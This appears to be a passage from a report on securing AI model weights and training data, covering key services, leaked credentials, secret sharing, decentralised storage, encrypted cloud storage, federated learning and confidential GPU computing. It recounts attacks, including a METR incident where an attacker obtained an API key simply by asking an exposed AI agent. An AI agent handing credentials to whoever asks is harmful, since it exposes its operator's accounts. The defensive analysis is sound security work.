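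The case matters for model weights because a key service relies on a login system to identify who is requesting a key. Someone who can forge login tokens could pose as an inference server and receive the data key, no matter how well the HSM protects the root key.

### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

Another security failure at Microsoft came to light in 2023. Its AI researchers had published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to download them from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which grants access to anyone who has the link. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the token covered the entire storage account, not just the models.

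The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also allowed visitors to change or delete files. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models, because their file format can run code when a program opens the file. Microsoft said the leak had exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

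The researchers first published the token in July 2020, set to expire in October 2021. When it expired, they extended it to October 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

Administrators would have struggled to find the token sooner. A user's browser creates this kind of token by signing it with the account's key, so Azure has no record of it and the account still looks private. To cancel one token, an administrator has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. Wiz recommends a different type of token, which Azure ties to a user's identity and limits to seven days, and a separate storage account for anything meant for outsiders. Encrypting the disks would not have protected the files, because the storage service returns them in readable form to anyone with a valid token.

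### Stolen keys in the AI industry in 2026

Several recent thefts involved API keys, the passwords that let software use a company's models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had one stolen in March 2026. A researcher had put an AI agent on a rented server behind a login page, but a bug in the AI-written app silently turned the login off. According to METR (2026), the attacker got the key by asking the agent for it. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

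METR's staff overlooked the theft because their normal tests also use models heavily and the developer had given them the credits, so no bill arrived. The key worked only for public models. METR keeps the keys to unreleased models separate, which limited the damage.

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use to reach different companies' models, suffered a more elaborate attack. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that the company published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key.

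In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' passwords and keys. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so checking it would have reassured users. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a signing key, which someone could steal. Its release system now proves its identity for each release and gets a certificate that expires within minutes. This change probably would not have stopped the October attacker, who used the release system itself to sign the malicious version.

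An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March, began with a credential that had been rotated but not fully revoked, according to the security company SOCRadar. One victim was Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, but the hackers' claim to have taken more than 4 terabytes is unverified, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. OpenAI began investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. An AI developer can therefore lose training data through a supplier even if it manages its own keys well.

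None of these thieves is known to have taken a key that decrypts model weights, but the LiteLLM cases show that replacing a key or deleting the file that exposed it gives little protection while the old key still works.

### Splitting a key between several people

A single copy of a root key is easy to lose, but every extra copy is another that thieves can steal. Shamir's threshold scheme solves this by splitting the key into n shares, so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

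The simplest version needs two shares and uses a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each share is its height at another value of x. Two shares are enough to determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 21 becomes 4.

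Suppose the secret is 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, which gives f(x) = 11 + 5x. The three shares, modulo 17, are:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 26, which becomes 9

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 10 / 2 = 5, and the secret, which is the value at x = 0, is 16 − 5 = 11.

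With only their own share, the first holder knows just that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16; if it were 1, the slope would be 15; and so on up to a secret of 16 and a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all 17 slopes were equally likely. The share therefore leaves every secret as likely as before, so more computing power would not help the holder find it.

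The remainders are essential. In ordinary arithmetic, the third share would be 26, and its holder would know that 26 minus the secret is a multiple of 3. The secret could then only be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, instead of any of the 17 numbers.

The scheme uses a parabola to require three shares, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, requiring k shares takes a curve of degree k − 1. For a real AES-256 key, the prime has to be larger than 2<sup>256</sup>, and each share is about as long as the key. That length is trivial for a 32-byte key, but splitting a whole weight file this way would take a lot of storage, because each share would be about as large as the file.

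Shamir recommends splitting a key into n = 2k − 1 shares, where any k of them can recover it. If three of five shares are needed, the owner can lose any two and still recover the key, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing about it. The owner can also give senior staff more shares, such as two for the head of security and one for everyone else.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, three executives insert cards that hold their shares into a machine that signs company cheques. The machine reconstructs the signing key, uses it and destroys it. Anyone who controls the machine while it holds the key can copy the key.

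Threshold decryption avoids this by combining the holders' answers instead of their shares. For any line modulo 17, the secret equals 10 × f(1) + 8 × f(3). The shares above give 160 + 72 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. The same sum works when the shares are exponents.

In one common type of public-key encryption, the sender publishes a number c and hides the data key using c<sup>11</sup>, where 11 is the private key. To unwrap the data key, the holders need c<sup>11</sup> but do not need to know 11:

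1. The first holder calculates c<sup>16</sup> and the third calculates c<sup>9</sup>, each on a separate machine.
2. A server raises the first answer to the power 10 and the second to the power 8, then multiplies them. The result is c<sup>232</sup>.
3. The method uses a number system in which powers of c repeat every 17 steps, so c<sup>232</sup> equals c<sup>11</sup>.

The server can now unwrap this data key, even though the private key has never existed on any of these machines. The holders can also create the private key jointly, so that nobody sees it at the start either.

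With numbers this small, the server could easily work out 16 from c<sup>16</sup>. Real systems use numbers so large that this should be infeasible. They often use elliptic curves, which the undisclosed weaknesses found with AI may affect. Threshold versions of the post-quantum methods are harder to build, because each holder's answer can leak a little about that holder's share.

Holders can also refresh their shares by adding a second random line that passes through zero. Adding 3x, for example, changes the three shares from 16, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 1. The new first and third shares still give the secret, because 10 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 28, which leaves 11 when divided by 17. A thief who stole the first share last month and the third today would calculate 10 × 16 + 8 × 1 = 168, which leaves 15. If the holders delete their old shares after each refresh, a thief has to collect enough shares between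 two refreshes to recover the secret.

Threshold decryption makes the root key much harder to steal, but the data key still arrives in plaintext on the server that requested it. The holders of the key shares also need to check requests independently. If they are automated services that all trust the same login system, a single forged token will get a response from each of them.

### Should the customer or the cloud provider hold the key?

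A developer that rents cloud machines can also rent a key management service. With AWS's standard service, customers share hardware security modules (HSMs) that AWS runs, and each customer sets the policies for its own keys. Encryption Consulting contrasts this with AWS CloudHSM, a dedicated device that only the customer can access. As a middle option, the customer can generate a root key and import it into the provider's HSM.

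AWS can use RSA to protect a key while it is being imported, so this connection should be among the first to move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their critical systems first.

Provider-held keys are convenient and probably harder to lose, because the provider employs specialists to run the HSMs and back up the keys, but the customer has to trust the provider's staff, its login system and its ability to resist government demands. A customer that holds its own keys can store files with a provider it does not fully trust. However, when the provider's machines run the model, the data key and the weights are both in those machines' memory.

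Customer-held keys therefore make most sense for old checkpoints and training data not in use, since these can stay encrypted for months. They add much less protection for a model that is answering users' requests. The interests are reversed when a developer installs a model on a customer's own machines, because the developer then wants to keep the key from the customer.

### The cost of losing a key

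Losing a root key makes every file it protects unreadable. A model in service might survive, because inference servers still hold its weights in memory and engineers could save a new copy before the servers restart. Archived checkpoints and training data are not held in memory this way, so they would be lost. An attacker with permission to delete keys could cause the same loss, so a key service should impose a waiting period before any deletion takes effect.

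Even experts can lose keys, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptographers, found in its 2025 online election. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. One trustee lost his part. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to void the election because nobody could decrypt the result. It then switched to a system that needs only two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). This system still works if one part is lost, but two dishonest trustees could read the votes.

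## Does spreading the files over many storage nodes make theft harder?

Spreading a file over many storage nodes makes it hard to destroy or alter. It makes theft harder only if the nodes are independent and their operators refuse to give pieces to strangers. Operators on public storage networks mostly don't refuse, so only encrypting the file before upload keeps it secret there. If anyone can download the ciphertext, a thief needs only the 32-byte key. Splitting an encrypted file among private sites protects better against theft and suits old checkpoints and archived data, but it does little to protect a model in service.

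### How the networks keep files available

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a peer-to-peer network that addresses files by their content, whereas a web address points to a server. Software runs a file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, which serves as the file's address. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the fingerprint and detect a change of even one bit. To find a file, a computer queries the computers it is connected to, then a directory spread across the network. IPFS itself does not pay hosts, so a file stays available only while someone chooses to host it.

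Filecoin, which uses the same underlying software, adds payment and audits. Filecoin's *Proofs* describes the procedure:

1. The storage provider "seals" the data, which means encoding it in a form that depends on the data, the provider and the time. The provider then sends the network a short proof of having done so.
2. From then on the provider has to prove regularly that it still holds the sealed data, each time within a 30-minute window.
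3. A provider that misses a proof forfeits collateral it deposited earlier.

Sealing takes long enough that throwing the data away and re-creating it for each audit would not pay.

Storj splits files instead of copying them whole. According to Storj's *Product Overview*, the user's software turns each file into 80 pieces and sends them to 80 nodes with different operators. In the company's example, any 29 pieces are enough to rebuild the file. Storj keeps a centralised index of the pieces on its own servers, called satellites, which also audit the nodes and pay their operators.

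The technique behind this is erasure coding, a close relative of Shamir's scheme for splitting keys. It can use the same line that hid the secret 11 behind a random slope of 5, except that the file now consists of both numbers. Three nodes store the line's heights modulo 17, which are 16, 4 and 9. Any two of them can rebuild the file, and each piece is half the file's size. However, each piece also reveals something about the file. Whoever holds the 16 knows that the two numbers add up to 16 modulo 17, which narrows 289 possible files to 17, and can work out either number by correctly guessing the other.

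Making storage reliable with whole copies takes a lot of space. *Walrus* (Danezis, Legner and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a third of all operators are malicious, a file needs 25 copies to reduce the chance that malicious operators hold every copy to about one in a trillion. Ordinary erasure coding achieves the same reliability with stored data totalling three times the file's size. But replacing one lost piece means moving about as much data as the whole file contains.

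Walrus, the network that Danezis and colleagues built, avoids this by arranging the file in a grid and encoding it in both directions. Each node stores one encoded row and one encoded column. In a large network, the rows take up three times the file's size and the columns another 1.5 times, for a total of 4.5 times the file's size. In return, a new node can rebuild a lost share by downloading roughly as much data as that share contained.

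Walrus had stored 686 terabytes by July 2026. A developer that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour would match that total in about two days.

### Encryption before upload

None of these techniques hides the file. ProtoSchool's tutorial *Verifying Storage on Filecoin* says that the Filecoin protocol "does not provide encryption", though people can store encrypted files on it. Filecoin's *Privacy & Access Control* refers developers to outside tools for encryption. Walrus uses the Sui blockchain for coordination, and Sui's *Encryption with Seal* says that "The blob on Walrus is always public" (a blob is a stored file). Anyone can therefore get the pieces on a Walrus node without breaking into it.

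Storj encrypts files by default. Storj's *How Encryption is Implemented* describes a design in which the user's software derives keys from a root secret that stays with the user. The software encrypts each segment of a file under a separate random key before splitting it, so the nodes hold only pieces of ciphertext. It also encrypts file names unless the user opts out.

One exception, made for convenience, is a gateway Storj hosts that imitates Amazon's storage service, which many programs are written to use. Storj's *Design Decision* acknowledges that users of this gateway pass their decryption information to a service that Storj runs. A developer who uses the gateway is therefore trusting Storj, even if they chose it to avoid trusting any single company. Storj suggests that customers who need end-to-end encryption encrypt the data themselves first.

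*Safecloud* (2026), a more recent design, explicitly relies on encryption for secrecy and on spreading the files for availability. Its security analysis allows the attacker to control any number of storage nodes and have them collude. The files stay secret because the nodes hold only ciphertext, so a single node would keep them just as secret. Enough colluding nodes could still withhold the files.

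### Four ways to split a terabyte

The splitting method can itself keep the data secret. Suppose a developer wants to divide 1 terabyte among ten nodes so that any five can restore it.

Erasure coding alone takes 2 terabytes, because each node stores a fifth of the file's size. Many systems use a version in which the first five pieces are the file cut into fifths, so one compromised node can expose 200 gigabytes of readable text. Even when every piece is a mixture of the fifths, patterns remain, because repetitions in the input produce repetitions in the output. Resch and Plank's *AONT-RS* shows an image whose outline is still visible after this kind of encoding.

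Applying Shamir's scheme to the whole file fixes the leak completely, but each share is as large as the file, so ten nodes need 10 terabytes to store a 1-terabyte file.

Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, found a way round this in 1993:

1. Encrypt the file with a random key.
2. Erasure-code the ciphertext into ten pieces.
3. Split the key into ten shares with Shamir's scheme.
4. Give each node one piece and one share.

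The result takes 2 terabytes plus 320 bytes for the key shares. In Krawczyk's own example, any three of five servers can recover a database, and his scheme adds 66% to the storage, compared with 400% for ordinary secret sharing. Unlike Shamir's scheme, his doesn't protect the file unconditionally, since a thief with the shares from four of the ten nodes could learn something about it by breaking the cipher. With AES-256 this weakness is very small, because Krawczyk proved that anyone who could tell two files apart from too few shares could also break the encryption.

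AONT-RS, which the storage company Cleversafe developed in 2007, needs no key shares. It builds on the cryptographer Ron Rivest's all-or-nothing transform. The software encrypts the file with a random key and calculates a hash of the entire ciphertext. It then combines the hash with the key, bit by bit, and attaches the result to the ciphertext. Someone with all the ciphertext can recalculate the hash and use it to recover the key, but someone missing a substantial part cannot. The software erasure-codes the whole package, so any five of ten pieces are enough to rebuild it. It also adds a known value to the file before encryption and checks it after decryption to detect whether anyone has tampered with the pieces.

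On Cleversafe's servers, the more secure setting wrote about 71 megabytes per second, compared with 119 for plain dispersal. Writing a 2-terabyte file at the more secure setting would have taken nearly eight hours. The processors limited the speed, and today's are much faster.

Resch and Plank see it as an advantage that there is no key to manage or lose. In an exchange quoted by Resch (2009) in *cleversafe says*, Russ Weeks objected that the transform "reduces the security of AES-256 to the security of the dispersal algorithm". He was right, and the same objection applies to Krawczyk's scheme, which stores the key shares next to the pieces. In both schemes, five dishonest operators can read the file without anyone else's help. A developer can prevent this by encrypting the file first and keeping the key somewhere else, as the last row of the table shows.

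| Method, for 1 TB on ten nodes with any five sufficient | Total storage | What four colluding nodes get | What five colluding nodes get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure coding alone | 2 TB | Up to 800 GB of the file | The file |
| Shamir's scheme on the whole file | 10 TB | Nothing | The file |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 2 TB + 320 bytes | Ciphertext | The file |
| AONT-RS | Just over 2 TB | Ciphertext | The file |
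| Encryption with a key kept elsewhere, then erasure coding | 2 TB | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

Resch and Plank point out that encryption is itself a form of secret sharing, in which the ciphertext and the key are two shares and a reader needs both. The last row therefore adds one more share, the key, which no storage operator has.

### The odds of stealing enough pieces

Suppose a developer uses Krawczyk's scheme on ten private nodes, and a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into each one, independently of the others. The chance of breaking into exactly k of the ten is C(10, k) × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>10−k</sup>, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes. Adding up the cases from five to ten gives a 0.16% chance that the thief breaks into enough nodes to steal the file, compared with 10% for a single server with the same defences.

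If there is also a 5% chance of one flaw that opens all ten nodes at once, such as a bug in their shared storage software, the thief succeeds in that 5% of cases and in 0.16% of the remaining 95%. The total is about 5.2%, some thirty times the earlier figure.

The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds. Its last column assumes that each node also has a 10% chance of going out of service.

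| Pieces needed, of ten | Theft, if nodes are independent | Theft, with a 5% shared flaw | Owner cannot recover the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 67% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 5 | 0.16% | 5.2% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 1 in 2.7 million | 5% | 7% |

Raising the number of pieces needed to rebuild a file makes theft harder but loss more likely, and going beyond five adds almost no protection when the nodes may share a flaw. Adding nodes doesn't solve this either. If a thief needed 29 of 80 pieces, as on Storj, independent break-ins would succeed about three times in 10 billion, but a 5% chance of a shared flaw would still give the thief a 5% chance of success. A developer with ten nodes would do better to run different software on them than to add seventy more.

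The 10% figure is made up for illustration, and the real chance depends on the attacker. If a state had a 30% chance of breaking into each node, it would get into at least five of the ten 15% of the time, even if the nodes shared no flaw.

### One operator behind many nodes

It is difficult to verify from outside that storage nodes are independent. In *The Cloud Strikes Back*, Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023) mapped IPFS 101 times over five weeks and found that almost 80% of the servers in its directory ran in commercial clouds. Three providers hosted 51.9% of all the servers in the directory. If a developer picked ten such servers at random, those three companies would host at least five of them about two-thirds of the time.

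An earlier study put the cloud's share below 3%, but the estimate depends heavily on the counting method. Counting every internet address that ever appears gives extra weight to home computers, because their addresses change often. Balduf and colleagues instead counted the machines in each snapshot and averaged the results.

A single operator can also pose as many operators, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This takes few resources; Balduf and colleagues ran 20 network identities on one virtual machine to record traffic. In storage networks, the usual worry is fraud. *Zero-Knowledge Proof in NuLink* (2024) explains that a provider could invent several identities, collect payment for several copies and store only one. Filecoin's sealing defends against this because each identity has to produce its own distinct encoding.

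Proofs of storage do nothing to stop theft. A thief who wants the pieces has good reason to store every one of them, and would pass the audits and collect the fees. The proofs establish that the data is there, but not who else reads it or whether five operators are really the same person.

The same problem affects networks that distribute keys. Seal, Sui's system for encrypting files on Walrus, uses several key servers, and a reader needs responses from a minimum number of them to decrypt a file. A program on the blockchain decides who may decrypt. Sui advises developers to choose servers with independent operators and to watch who can update the program, since that person could change the rules to gain access. It also tells them not to use Seal for highly sensitive data such as health records or government secrets, a category that surely includes unreleased weights.

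### Public ciphertext helps the thief

Theft is harder to detect from public storage than from an ordinary private server. Copying two terabytes out of a data centre takes hours, and a transfer of that size is one of the few signs of theft that a security team can hope to notice. If the ciphertext is already on a public network, a thief can download it from elsewhere, without hurrying, and only has to take the key from the data centre.

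The owner also cannot withdraw the file, because no server controls access to a public file, and re-encrypting it leaves copies of the old ciphertext in circulation. By default, every IPFS computer that downloads a file starts offering it to others, so copies may spread without the owner's involvement. An attacker who hopes to "harvest now, decrypt later" can download the ciphertext without intercepting network traffic.

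Private networks offer deletion, within limits. According to *Decentralized Storage And Self-Sovereign Identity For Document-Based Claims* (2024), Storj nodes confirm a deletion with a signed message, and a periodic clean-up catches any deletions they missed. The signature proves that the operator promised to delete the data, but not that the operator kept no copy.

Traffic also reveals information. An IPFS computer looking for a file first asks all its connected neighbours, often several hundred. One monitoring node that Balduf and colleagues set up collected such requests for nine months. Someone watching a developer's servers could see a new file appear and hundreds of machines fetch it within the hour, and infer that a new model was about to launch. Hiding these patterns is possible in principle, but the known methods are slow or depend on certain servers never colluding.

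### Attacks on encrypted cloud storage

If files are kept secret by encrypting them before upload, their secrecy depends on the software that encrypts them. That software holds the keys, and it gathers and decrypts the pieces on every download. Commercial services that offer end-to-end encryption have tested this approach at scale. Each relies on one company's servers but, like Storj, promises that files are encrypted on the user's device and that the company cannot read them.

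MEGA was the largest of these services, with more than 250 million users. *MEGA: Malleable Encryption Goes Awry* (Backendal, Haller and Paterson, 2022) presents five attacks that MEGA, or anyone who took over its servers, could use to read users' files and plant files that passed all the client's checks. Four were practical, and none broke AES. MEGA's servers stored each user's private key encrypted, but the encryption was malleable, which means that someone without the encryption key could alter the ciphertext in useful ways. Whoever controlled the servers could alter it, watch how the user's software responded, and work out the private key. An authentication tag would have stopped this.

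MEGA responded by adding checks on the private keys. *Caveat Implementor! Key Recovery Attacks on MEGA* then showed that attackers could exploit those checks with only slightly more effort than the original attacks required. A thorough repair would have meant re-encrypting all of the roughly 1,000 petabytes MEGA stored, which would have taken more than half a year at its peak bandwidth.

In 2024 Hofmann and Truong, in *End-to-End Encrypted Cloud Storage in the Wild*, examined five more services with a combined 22 million users, again assuming a hostile server. They found severe flaws in four: Sync, pCloud, Icedrive and Seafile. Some were simple:

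- Sync and pCloud let the server slip in its own encryption keys, so that users unknowingly encrypted new files for the attacker.
- Sync's sharing links contained the password for the file, and clicking one sent the password to the server.
- A hostile server could push Seafile's software back to an older protocol, which made passwords easier to guess.
- Seafile and pCloud encrypted files in chunks without authenticating the list, so the server could remove chunks or change their order.

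The last of these would let an attacker damage a weight file. The fifth service, Tresorit, was not vulnerable to most of the attacks. All five services revealed at least how users had organised their folders.

The companies responded differently. Kaspersky's *How safe is encrypted file storage?* reports that by the end of 2024, Seafile had fixed the protocol flaw, Sync had announced a fix for its links, and Nextcloud had redesigned its encryption after Albrecht, Backendal and colleagues broke it in a separate paper, *Share with Care*. Icedrive decided to change nothing, and pCloud called the attacks theoretical. Tresorit told Infosecurity Magazine that it would let users verify each other's keys from 2025.

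Theory has advanced faster than products. *A Formal Treatment of End-to-End Encrypted Cloud Storage* (2024) gave the first precise definition of what such a service should guarantee, and a design that provably meets it. Janneck and Riepel (2026), in *Secure Cloud Storage*, proved that a slightly modified version of that design also withstands an attacker who chooses which users to compromise as the attack unfolds. But Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in password managers that store their data in the cloud.

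An AI developer can avoid most of this. It doesn't need shared folders or password recovery, where many of the flaws arose, and it can encrypt files with its own well-reviewed tool before any storage company's software handles them. The tool should authenticate the order of the chunks and keep its keys in the developer's own key service. An attacker who compromises the client can still read the files, because the client has the key and the readable file at the same time.

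### Leaving training data with its owners

Training data offers another option, which is not to collect it at all. In federated learning, the data stays with the hospitals, companies or phone users that own it, and the model travels:

1. A central server sends the current weights to each participant.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each sends back the resulting changes to the weights, called an update.
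4. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts again.

There is then no central collection to steal, but an update can reveal the data it was computed from. In the simplest case, a single artificial neuron multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds a constant. When the neuron makes an error, the correction to each weight is proportional to the error times that weight's input, and the correction to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If a participant trains on one example with inputs 3 and 7, and the error term is 0.2, the corrections are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and recover 3 and 7 exactly.

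Real updates combine many examples and many layers, which makes reconstruction harder, but researchers have still recovered recognisable images and passages of text from updates based on small batches. In many language models, an update also shows directly which words the batch contained, because training changes only those words' entries in the model's input table.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 4, 7 and 1. The first and second agree on 20, the first and third on 5, and the second and third on 9. They send:

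- 4 + 20 + 5 = 29
- 7 − 20 + 9 = −4
- 1 − 5 − 9 = −13

The server adds these up and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1, because the random numbers cancel out. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders, as in Shamir's scheme, so that each number the server receives looks completely random. If a hospital drops out halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the participants use a threshold scheme beforehand to share the information needed to reconstruct them.

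The server still learns the total. If it runs two of the three hospitals itself, it can subtract their updates from the total to get the third's, so here too one operator posing as many defeats the protection. The finished model may also have memorised some of the data, which secure aggregation does not prevent. Adding random noise to the updates reduces both leaks but makes the model less accurate.

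Federated learning protects the training data by giving every participant a copy of the model. This is the larger drawback for a frontier developer, which wants to keep the weights secret. Size is also an obstacle. For a trillion-parameter model, each round would send 2 terabytes to every participant, and each participant would need a cluster able to train the model. The method suits small models, such as those that suggest words on a phone keyboard, or groups of organisations that are willing to share the trained model.

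### Would this suit model weights?

Storage networks advertise security as well as reliability. Storj calls its service "extremely secure, private, and durable" and claims "resistance to hacking". The durability claim is plausible, since a file can be rebuilt from 29 of its 80 pieces, even if the other 51 are lost. The security depends almost entirely on the encryption in the user's software, which would work equally well with one ordinary server. Storj's satellites and gateway are also the kind of central points that decentralisation is supposed to remove.

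Decentralised storage networks work well for openly released weights. The weights don't need to be secret, users can check the file's fingerprint to confirm that it is genuine, and no single company can withdraw it.

Dispersal is most useful for protecting secret weights when a developer stores old checkpoints privately. Resch and Plank describe an archive that the Museum of Broadcast Communications keeps at eight US sites on three power grids. Any 10 of its 16 pieces restore a file, and 40 terabytes of recordings take up 64 terabytes of disk. If each site holds two pieces, a thief has to break into five sites, and the museum can lose three and still restore its files. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by encrypting the checkpoints, spreading the pieces across several cloud companies and keeping the key in a separate key service. A thief would then have to steal enough pieces to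 restore a file and also get the key.

Dispersal gives no such protection to a model in service. Each inference site has to collect enough pieces to rebuild the file and then decrypt it, so an intruder on one inference server gets the whole model without breaking into any storage nodes. A large service has many such sites. RAND advises keeping fewer copies of the weights, on fewer and better guarded machines, which is the opposite of decentralisation. No frontier developer is publicly known to store its unreleased weights on a decentralised network.

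## Can weights and data stay protected while a model is running?

A processor can hide weights and data from the machine's administrator even while a model is running. This method, called confidential computing, runs a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of the processor whose memory nobody outside can read. On recent Nvidia GPUs, a well-configured AI service loses only a few percent of its speed. The owner of the weights still has to trust the chip makers and all the code inside the TEE, but no longer the cloud provider's staff.

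### How a processor hides memory from its administrator

A cloud server runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides the machine into virtual machines for different customers. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read every customer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this with three mechanisms.

The first is memory encryption. The processor creates a random AES key for each protected virtual machine and never lets the key leave the chip. A circuit on the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who removes the memory chips gets only ciphertext. The calculations still use plaintext, but only inside the processor.

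As well as encrypting a customer's data, the processor isolates it from the hypervisor, which could otherwise make the processor fetch and decrypt it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) place a small program signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machine. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and the hardware checks it. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, so neither system guarantees availability.

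The third mechanism is a root key, a secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Without it, a dishonest administrator could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was protected. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the machine's software, called a measurement. It then signs a statement of the measurement and the machine's settings with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check this signed statement, called an attestation, from anywhere.

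Intel also has an older system, SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX is much easier to use for complex AI software, but its users have to trust an entire operating system inside the protected area.

### Adding the GPU

Protecting a large model while it runs requires a TEE on the GPU as well as the main processor, because the GPU does most of the calculation. Nvidia's H100, which gained this feature in 2023, was the first commercial GPU with a TEE. The H100's TEE works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

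Nvidia has published little about how the two establish trust. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver, the program that controls it from inside the virtual machine:

1. As the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of its firmware, the software built into the device.
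2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for different directions and kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from nearly all its control settings.
4. The GPU signs a report of its own measurements, using a key derived from a secret fused into the chip.
5. Software in the virtual machine traces the signature to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.
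6. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them from the buffer and decrypts them. Each message uses a new counter value, so if an attacker resends an old message, it fails the authentication check.

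Gu and colleagues found some gaps. The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but their headers were not, so a hostile host could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands. The host could also infer something about the size of transfers from how long they took, and could still read 1,042 control settings, not all of which Nvidia has documented. None of this exposed any weights, but the researchers could not inspect the closed software that transfers the weights, so they marked its security as unknown. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

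The weights are plaintext inside the H100's own memory, protected by access rules instead of encryption. That memory sits in the same package as the processor, and opening the package would probably destroy it. Accounts of the newer Blackwell generation conflict. Chrapek and colleagues write that it encrypts GPU memory, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory as firewalled but not encrypted. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed on a Blackwell B300, which fits their description but does not prove it.

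Unlike the H100, Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. But the host still runs the software that sets up the switches on those links, and Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not cover that software. A customer who rents part of an eight-GPU machine therefore cannot verify how it routes the traffic.

### One launch, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build an AI service on this hardware. In its design, the model owner has the weights, the data owner sends prompts and receives answers, and the service provider runs the machines. Each of these three parties treats the others as possible attackers, and the design assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the network and storage.

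A launch goes roughly like this:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights, puts the ciphertext in cloud storage and gives the key to a key service. The service's policy lists the measurements of approved software.
2. The provider starts that software in a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
3. The software fetches the encrypted weights and creates a temporary key pair.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the measurement and the temporary public key.
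5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they pass, it encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.
7. Prompts enter and answers leave through one predefined connection, and the software offers no command for exporting weights.

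The temporary key in step 4 ensures that only the TEE that produced the attestation can read the key service's reply. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine attestation and ask the key service to send the data key somewhere else, because the host relays all the messages.

Requiring an attestation before releasing keys addresses much of the weakness in ordinary key services. An intruder who takes over the host can steal its credentials, but cannot produce an attestation showing that approved software is running in a TEE the intruder controls.

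Users can protect their prompts in the same way, by checking the attestation and encrypting each prompt so that only the TEE can read it. Data owners can also protect training data this way. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, describes hospitals and drug developers pooling patient records in a TEE that none of them can look into. Unlike federated learning, this approach does not give every participant a copy of the model.

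### Where the scheme can still fail

The key service's policy now decides who gets the weights, so an attacker may find it easier to change the policy than to attack the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner whose administrator account at Amazon's cloud is compromised. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to allow his own requests, and decrypts them. The paper compares three places to run the key service:

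| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
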